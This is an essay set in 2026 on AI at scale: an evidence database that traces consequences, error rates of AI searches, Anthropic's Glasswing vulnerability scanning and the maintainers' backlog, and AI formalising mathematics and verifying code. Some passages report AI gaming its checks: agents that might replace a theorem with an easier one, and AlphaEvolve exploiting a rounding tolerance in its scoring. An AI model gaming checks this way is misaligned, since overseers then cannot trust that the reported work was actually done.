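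American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a different disease, so a promising match can reach a patient without a new approval. But one patient's recovery is weak evidence, because some people get better anyway. A trial with a comparison group can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery and show whether the dose is safe for people with the new disease. Trials need money, doctors and patients, so running one leaves less for others. Pesce's claim that using cheap AI thinking for one purpose takes nothing away from another therefore doesn't apply to trials, and it is an exaggeration even for the computing.

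### A knowledge base that checks its own conclusions

Forethought describes its knowledge base in one sentence, so an invented example may help. A health agency's database contains three trials of a drug. Trial A found that the drug cut deaths by 30%, trial B by 10% and trial C by 5%. Trial A was the largest, so it gets half the weight in the combined estimate, while B gets 30% and C gets 20%, which gives a 19% cut in deaths. The agency recommends any drug that cuts deaths by at least 15%, so it has recommended this one and plans to buy two million doses.

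Then a journal retracts trial A.

1. **Find what the news affects.** A model compares the retraction with every entry in the database, including entries that have no recorded link to the trial. It finds the combined estimate.
2. **Recalculate.** Without trial A, the estimate is (0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%) / 0.5, or 8%.
3. **Follow the consequences.** The recommendation required 15%, so it no longer holds. The plan to buy two million doses depended on the recommendation.
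4. **Stop where nothing changes.** A conclusion about side effects came only from trials B and C. It stands, so the system doesn't need to re-examine anything that depends on it.
5. **Flag what needs a rethink.** The system can correct the estimate itself, but it alerts a person to the recommendation and the purchase.

With 10,000 entries and 50 new facts a day, the first step takes 500,000 comparisons daily. At the earlier estimate of a fiftieth of a cent for a small model to read a page, these cost $100. But if the model wrongly reports a connection in 1% of cases, it produces about 5,000 false alarms a day. Mistakes can also build up along a chain of conclusions. If the system gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets a whole chain of five right only 77% of the time.

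People already do this kind of work by hand when the stakes are high enough. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, Justice Stephen Breyer listed 573 agency arrangements that the majority's decision might affect. RegLab suggests that tools like STARA could help legislators see how a bill would affect existing law.

Parts of such a knowledge base already exist. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a Nature report that Otto-SR updated one medical review in 20 minutes. Otto-SR covers the step from new studies to a revised estimate. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a small public site, links its claims about AI research tools to their sources, a record that a system would need to trace consequences. Goldhaber's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* proposes shared tools in which language models do the clerical work and people occasionally step in to judge. The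 hardest part to build may be the middle step, which has to follow a change through several kinds of conclusion without raising too many false alarms.

### Small error rates and large numbers of errors

The table applies each study's rates to its full results to show how many errors these searches produce. The figures for false finds are estimates, as are the misses for the deeds, the Cochrane reviews and the AI papers.

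| Search | Finds | False finds | Real items missed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara deeds | 7,500 | 75 | 45 | Lawyers confirmed over 4,500 for removal of the wording |
| San Francisco commissions | 144 | 9 | None of 111 known | A city task force used the results |
| Federal crimes | 1,983 | 40 | 3 of 1,469 known | A list |
| Reports to Congress | 6,814 sections | 270 | 7 of 1,449 known | A list |
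| Records for 12 Cochrane reviews | 3,200 | 3,100 | 4 of 114 studies | Significance changed in three reviews |
| Mistakes in AI papers | 11,650 | 2,000 | 6,500 | A list with suggested fixes |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The figure for federal crimes comes from a sample of 50 finds, one of which was wrong. With a sample that small, the true number of false finds could be anywhere from about seven to 200.

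The counts of misses are probably too low for the legal codes. Researchers had built the earlier list of crimes with key phrases, and STARA also used a keyword filter, so an unusually worded crime could be missing from both. Surani and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The older methods also made many errors. The earlier list missed about a quarter of the federal crimes now known, and at their measured rate, the people compared with otto-SR would have missed about 21 of the 114 studies. For someone deciding whether to use one of these systems, the useful comparison is with the method it would replace.

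The harm an error could do also matters. In Santa Clara, a lawyer reviews every find, the county keeps the original record, and California law protects the county from liability if it misses a covenant or removes the wrong words. A missed study in a medical review could do more harm, because doctors may rely on the review's conclusion for years.

Santa Clara's search and San Francisco's review of required reports both led to official action. In each case, someone with the authority to act was waiting for the results. California had ordered its counties to find and remove the covenants, and San Francisco's city attorney could draft an ordinance. The Cochrane reanalysis changed some scientific conclusions, but that alone doesn't change what doctors prescribe.

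A complete list of federal reports may achieve little unless someone acts on it. By law, agencies should publish 1,119 of the reports STARA found, but only 42 were on the official website. Congress has also ignored problems it already knew about. The Federal Reserve still sends it a yearly report on obstacles to circulating $1 coins, although the government had stopped making them for circulation by 2012. The Federal Reserve has been asking Congress to drop the requirement ever since.

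## What happened when AI searched the world's software for flaws?

By November 2026, Anthropic's models had listed nearly 38,000 suspected security flaws in free software that much of the internet relies on. As far as Anthropic knew, the software's maintainers had repaired 629 of them. Finding flaws had become easy, but there were now too few people to check and repair them.

The search is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because attackers could use it too. These partners searched their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. Each open-source project has maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. Many are unpaid volunteers.

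### Why flaws used to be hard to find

Some flaws are fairly easy to find by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what crashes it. Others appear only when distant parts of a program interact in an unusual order. Finding those usually took an expert who understood all the parts, and such experts were scarce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes two flaws that had been in the Firefox browser for 15 and 20 years.

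Mozilla had tried earlier models, including GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. Better models helped, and so did having them test the possible flaws they found. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

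A scan begins with a map of the code, which helps the model find the parts attackers are most likely to target. Agents then search many parts at once. At Mozilla, each job covered one file and ran on its own temporary machine, where an agent was told to find a bug and build a test that triggers it. If the test doesn't work, the system can discard the suspected bug before a person reviews it.

The next step is triage, deciding whether a flaw is real, new and serious. Anthropic hired six security firms to do most of this. They reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw), and users have to install it.

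### The funnel in May

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives these figures for open-source software:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects scanned | Over 1,000 |
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
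| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

If the unchecked findings proved accurate as often as the checked ones, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. But only 14% of the serious flaws that maintainers knew about had been patched. Anthropic gave three reasons. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

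### Six months later

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) records the May counts for all severities, so they can be compared with the dashboard's counts.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 6,376 | 4,476 |
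| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 4,283 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 2,184 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

Every stage after discovery sped up, but both backlogs grew. Findings awaiting review rose from about 21,000 to 31,600, and reported flaws without a known patch tripled to about 4,460. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch those flaws, even if no more reports arrived. Some will never need a patch, because the report was wrong or the flaw doesn't matter. The share of reports that maintainers had responded to fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

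The November figures also weaken Anthropic's first explanation for the low number of patches. By then, the reports from May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched, unless many of the reports were duplicates.

Anthropic is responsible for some of the delay. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that the firms had checked. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. The remaining 3,225 reports to maintainers were sent without this check.

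### Is 217 the right number of fixes?

The project's most prominent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, about 0.6% of the findings, with only 15 of them coming after early September. Garrity also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and asks how Anthropic can still claim that 94.2% are real.

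*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares these claims with Anthropic's records. The 217 counts only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, a public list with one entry per finding. The dashboard's 629 counts every reported flaw for which, as far as Anthropic knows, maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck's post ends by advertising VulnCheck's products, which may explain the sharp tone but doesn't make the figures wrong. KIberblick also has an interest, since it runs a small AI scanner.

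The ledger's count of 217 fixes is almost certainly too low. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and it has lagged before. In June, VulnCheck noticed that it showed 27 fixes when Anthropic was already reporting 88 published advisories. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Over the next two months, the dashboard's total rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. Garrity also lists 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of known vulnerabilities, which suggests that more than 217 have been fixed.

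Developers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so it is fairer to count only reported flaws. They fixed 629 of those 5,087, or 12%, which is still poor but about 20 times VulnCheck's rate.

Garrity makes a stronger point about the limits of the 94.2% figure. It covers only the findings that the firms have reviewed, a sixth of the total, and these aren't a random sample because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. The figure also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states this openly, but it means a finding can be "valid" without helping anyone.

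The model also overstates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

VulnCheck's observation that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws is weaker evidence. We can't tell from the count alone whether the number is low because Glasswing is achieving its goal of getting flaws fixed before attackers use them, or because most of the flaws were never much use to an attacker.

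### Where repair kept up

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). In April, Mozilla released fixes for 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The 680 open-source projects that have received flaw reports from Anthropic together patched about 97 of the reported flaws a month between May and November.

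Companies that scanned their own code also fixed flaws quickly. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that explains each flaw and drafts instructions for a patch. In the three weeks after its release to business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure, the process of reporting a flaw privately and agreeing when to publish it.

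This is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the companies found, how many companies there were or how serious the flaws were. Mozilla's 271 counts only the flaws it fixed in that release, so the figure doesn't show whether a backlog remained.

Other cases suggest that ownership isn't the whole explanation. Firefox is open source, but over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and they worked long days. Volunteers can also be fast. KIberblick says its scanner has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects and that 80% now have a fix. That averages eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5. Cornelißen attributes the difference in fix rates to checking every finding and including a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. These are KIberblick's own figures for a few projects, which may have had unusually responsive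 maintainers.

| Who did the repairs | Flaws found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | Not stated | 271 |
| Claude Security customers, three weeks | Not stated | Over 2,100 |
| 15 projects scanned by KIberblick | 120 | About 96 |
| 680 projects with reports from Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 |

Owning the code probably helps mainly because the owner has staff and controls the timing. A company can run a scan when its engineers are free to deal with the results, and can move people from other work if there are too many results to handle. A volunteer receives reports whenever outsiders choose to send them. Many outsiders may also send reports at once, so the average of 7.5 reports from Anthropic may understate the load.

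### The maintainers' side

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, one of its maintainers, has described the year on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In June he apologised to other contributors in *Daniel's week* (2026) because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. Later that month, he announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts.

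Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break went fine. The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation. There were no emergencies, and no company bought a support contract to get coverage during the break. He added that nobody could know yet whether attackers had benefited from it.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed with a break from 17 September to 6 October. Its security team assigns CVE numbers, the official identifiers for vulnerabilities. It had issued 146 in 2026 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that most of the people who check and patch these flaws are unpaid. September was the team's busiest month so far, although the team was closed for almost half the month.

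In 2025, the trouble was "AI slop", reports of flaws that don't exist. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other recent posts, Stenberg says such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Nearly all the reports he gets now involve AI, and they are typically accurate but far too long. Better reports have made the job harder, because a real flaw needs a decision and often a fix, whereas an invented one can be dismissed.

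Anthropic has responded to its own backlog by passing some of the checking to maintainers who want it. OSS Scanner, which it launched in October, sends findings to projects that sign up, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. In an early trial, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong.

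Curl signed up and received 45 reports on 5 November. VulnCheck cited an early tally in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34 as vulnerabilities. Their initial verdict on all 45, which they may still revise, was harsher:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

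Of the 45 reports, 91% identified a real problem, close to the 94.2% that the security firms confirm, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The scanner itself had rated 44 of them as low severity, and curl has recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says the project may leave the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

Ignoring the reports would be risky, though. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. According to Stenberg's posts, including *Scrutinize our assessments*, the maintainers confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. They acted quickly because the flaw was serious, but they first had to pick it out from a stream of reports, most of which were not serious.

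Since 26 October, curl has handled all reports of low- or medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to study these flaws, which Stenberg accepts in order to keep the project going.

### Can AI write the patches too?

AI already writes some of the fixes. OSS Scanner includes a proposed patch with many of its reports, and Claude Security's customers have made 2,100 fixes, which shows that businesses will use AI for repairs on a large scale. But only a few of the patches in curl's November batch were almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to work through a long report and write the fix. Of the 41 real problems, 11 were still unfixed when Stenberg described the results.

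Even perfect patches would remove only part of the work of repair. Suppose a report takes a maintainer six hours: two to judge whether the flaw is real and serious, two to write the patch, and two to review, test and release it. A perfect patch saves two hours, so the maintainer can handle 50% more reports. If the patch needs an hour of correction, the gain falls to 20%.

On the same assumption, judging curl's 45 reports would take 90 hours and turn up five minor vulnerabilities. A scanner that could identify which bugs matter might therefore save maintainers more time than one that wrote better patches. A bug's severity depends on how people use the software, and Stenberg says many of the AI reports rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to try.

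New patches also attract more reports. Whenever curl announces fixes, researchers use their models to look for mistakes in them and for similar flaws nearby. This makes the software safer, but faster patching can therefore create more work.

Money could pay for more reviewers. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for 175 engineers for one year. They would still need time to learn each project, and existing maintainers would have to teach them.

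Developers can also find flaws before the code reaches users. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers submit it. A flaw caught then needs no public advisory or emergency update, and the person who wrote the code still remembers how it works. This could slow the growth of the next backlog, as could proving software correct before release, but scanning new changes doesn't help with the 31,600 older findings that nobody has reviewed.

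## What becomes possible when proofs are cheap to write and check?

Curl's maintainers have to judge every report themselves, but mathematicians can leave much of the checking to a program. Somebody first has to write the argument as a formal proof, which spells out every step.

Ordinary proofs leave out whatever an expert can fill in, while a formal proof needs a rule that permits every step. For example, any mathematician will accept without argument that the sum of two even numbers is even. A formal proof starts from the definition of an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are therefore 2*k* and 2*m*, and their sum is 2*k* + 2*m*. The distributive law turns this into 2(*k* + *m*), which is even because *k* + *m* is a whole number.

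Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it called the kernel, several thousand lines long, makes the final check, so bugs in the rest of Lean, including the tools that suggest or fill in steps, can't let a false proof through.

When a computer can check a proof, nobody has to trust its author. A careless student or a malfunctioning agent can submit a thousand wrong proofs, and rejecting them takes only computing time. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris, relies on this when he has agents formalise research papers. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026), he explains that a very cheap model writes much of the Lean code and gets about 80% of it right, and better models repair the rest. A 145-page paper took about 36 hours. He recommends a $200-a-month AI subscription, ideally two.

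Checking also makes it safe to divide the work. To prove C, one agent can prove A, another can prove B, and a third can prove that A and B together imply C, without any of them reading the others' proofs. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes this as breaking up a problem and reassembling it with confidence in every piece.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, though. An agent struggling to prove a statement could replace it with an easier one and prove that instead. Armstrong therefore "freezes" the main statements so that his agents can't edit them. Definitions can be wrong too. In May, Meta published what it said were formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

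### Fermat and the enormous theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (The Next Web) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise a proof of the theorem. He has led a community effort to do so since 2024. In his talk *On the ingredients for Fermat*, Buzzard said he wasn't claiming that the project would finish in five years. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s.

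Anthropic's 11-day run covered the whole proof. Its human supervisor, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to work on next, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Afterwards, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents had proved the theorem as it was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

The other large project was the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, where each can be undone and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one in the collection. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller groups, and the classification lists all the finite ones. Its proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's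 engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that wrote the whole proof in Lean.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, rerun | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions from one researcher | None during the run | Axiom's staff directed the agents |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |

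The rerun's lead agent did get 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left, as Martin notes.

Few people had expected the classification to be finished so soon. In an online discussion, *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu, 2024), Buzzard said it would be "hopeless trying to get humans to do it", but that AI might soon do a decent job. Fifteen people had needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one important part of the classification. The original paper on the theorem is 255 pages long, so at the same pace 15,000 pages would have taken them about 350 years.

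AI had already made this much faster. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a team based at Tsinghua University used AI to work through 1,037 pages of the literature in about seven months. In early September, one of its members said that completing the work was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced a full formalisation less than eight weeks later.

The cost is modest for projects of this size. The agents in the first Fermat run wrote about six billion tokens. At the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $40 per million tokens written, that would cost $240,000, or about $8 for each intermediate theorem. Including the cost of the tokens they read could multiply this several times, but even a few million dollars would be cheap compared with centuries of skilled work.

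Nobody is likely to read all 43.1 million lines of the classification's proof, which would take nine years of full-time reading at 40 lines a page and a minute a page. People who want to rely on the proof need to check only the final statement and the definitions behind it. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line about whole numbers. The classification's statement is harder to check because it has to describe 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. A wrong definition of one exceptional group would produce a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. In the 2024 discussion, Johan Commelin, who now directs the Mathlib Initiative, wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs. According to Quanta, he has since said that Axiom's team has "done impressive things", and other independent experts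 are also satisfied.

### What the old proof had wrong

Translating the classification into Lean exposed many errors in the published papers. Most were trivial, such as misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 that were more noteworthy. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and closed the gap with a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976.

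Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was finished, but one part had a serious gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill. A second gap, in a proof that many other results depend on, went unrepaired for 40 years. None of the errors turned out to make the classification false, so the main gain from checking the proof is confidence. That gain is much greater for newer or more doubtful proofs.

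For example, Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. After he corrected some problems, it ran to more than 500 pages. A formal version passed a computer check on 10 November 2026. Five years earlier, this would have been a major undertaking. In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for help checking one of his own theorems in Lean. According to Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, the work was finished in July 2022, after 19 months and contributions from many volunteers.

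Formal proofs are also easy to reuse. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anyone can now use its theorems in a new proof without checking them again.

### Thousands of problems at once

A mathematician usually works on a few problems at a time and chooses them carefully, because each may take years. When an attempt takes little effort and a reliable checker can verify the result, it is reasonable to try a whole list of problems.

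Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started the Equational Theories Project in 2024 to see what becomes possible when proofs are easy to write and check. The project took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and tested, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second. For instance, the law *x* · *y* = *y* · *x* doesn't imply (*x* · *y*) · *z* = *x* · (*y* · *z*). Averaging two numbers satisfies the first law, because their order doesn't matter, but breaks the second. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. Volunteers and conventional theorem-proving programs settled every pair with little help from language models, and Lean checked the answers.

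In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 varied problems. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs that search for a mathematical object, scores what the programs find, and keeps improving the best programs. It matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several.

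OpenAI released a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026. Its unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Almost all of the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

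Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. Only 9% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, a person who spent two years on each problem would succeed about once every 20 years, which is too rarely to build a career.

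Such calculations are meaningful only if failures are public too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom object that announced successes are usually "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI models the same 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty from those posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model could spend $300 per problem and had to submit its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. If Astra used the full budget on every problem, its two solutions cost $20,400 in total. Astra's 3% is hard to compare with OpenAI's 9% because the problems and models were different.

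The recent solutions include some of the most prominent open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to settle one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the pattern of the prime numbers, on 20 November.

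There is little evidence that AI does best at finding counterexamples, even though a machine can try enormous numbers of cases. Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, and djbinder found a similar share for AI among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter for people over the past decade.

### What breadth adds

When AI can attempt every problem, mathematicians don't have to guess which ones it can solve. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. Failures are therefore useful too, because they suggest which problems need a new idea, although another model or a longer run might still succeed.

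A model that works in every field can also apply methods from one field to problems in another. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite technique that replaces a curved space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Few people who work on either problem would have known the technique.

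People still have a lot to do before a mass attempt can start. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. After OpenAI's release, the work shifted to checking. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

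Understanding the results will take longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he argues that some would become useful once the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource and warns that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour can set off a massive AI effort. People learn from working on problems, and an answer that arrives before anyone has developed the surrounding theory may be worth less to the field.

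### Programs with proofs

Proofs can also show that software works. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test, but a proof can cover all of them.

Until recently, proving that code behaves as specified was practical only for small and very important programs. The classic example is seL4, an operating system kernel that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe in *seL4* (2009). The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into proving the kernel itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods.

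That is about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. Most software companies tested their code instead, and accepted that some flaws would reach users and that other people could find those flaws by scanning.

By 2025, AI could write many small verified programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks were mostly short exercises, and the models are now old.

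In 2026, Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes the project in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude's version passed the library's existing tests. Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns exactly the original.

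Translating old code is a promising use of verification because so much of it is in C, which lets a program read or write outside the memory meant for it. Attackers often exploit such mistakes. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could make them, so successfully translating a program into ordinary Rust removes these flaws without a separate proof. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme in 2024 to automate translating C into Rust. Anthropic reports that its latest models have helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations".

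A translation also comes with a specification, because the new program should do whatever the old one did. An agent could try to prove that the two give the same output for every input. But a new program that matched the old one exactly would reproduce its mistakes, and developers would want some deliberate differences, such as fixes for security holes.

Writing proofs may no longer be the main obstacle. Armstrong's agents wrote 270,000 lines of Lean for one paper in a day and a half, more lines than the seL4 proof contains. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the proofs are in different languages, and proofs about real programs involve much tedious detail about memory and hardware. Even so, a hundredfold fall in labour would reduce 20 person-years of work to about ten person-weeks.

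### A sorting program that doesn't sort

A proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers into ascending order, but the specification requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and Lean would accept the proof.

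The table shows what happens to the input 3, 1, 3 as the specification improves. Each row keeps the requirements above it.

| Requirement added | A program that satisfies it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return nothing | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same values as the input | Replace repeated values with the smallest one, then sort | 1, 1, 3 |
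| Each value appears as often as in the input | Sort properly | 1, 3, 3 |

The third specification would pass a quick review. Its program gives the right answer whenever all the numbers are different, so tests without repeated values wouldn't catch the mistake either.

The last specification determines the right output but doesn't limit how long the program may take. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one meets the specification. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so a program checking a billion arrangements a second could take 77 years to sort them.

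The theorem about zlib has a similar gap. Alone, it doesn't guarantee that files get any smaller, because a program that leaves every file unchanged also gives back exactly the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan ran Morrison's program on over 100 million random inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. He did find a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash the unverified part of Morrison's program that opens archive files.

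Programs that search intensively for a solution are good at finding gaps between what people ask for and what a checker tests. In the AlphaEvolve study, the researchers asked for points with certain distances exactly equal, but their scoring program allowed a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of each other, so the program counted the distances as equal.

Before anyone relies on a specification, AI agents could test it by writing hundreds of deliberately bad programs that satisfy it, each of which would reveal a missing requirement. They could also draft several specifications independently and look for inputs on which the drafts conflict. Both methods would probably have caught the mistakes in the table.

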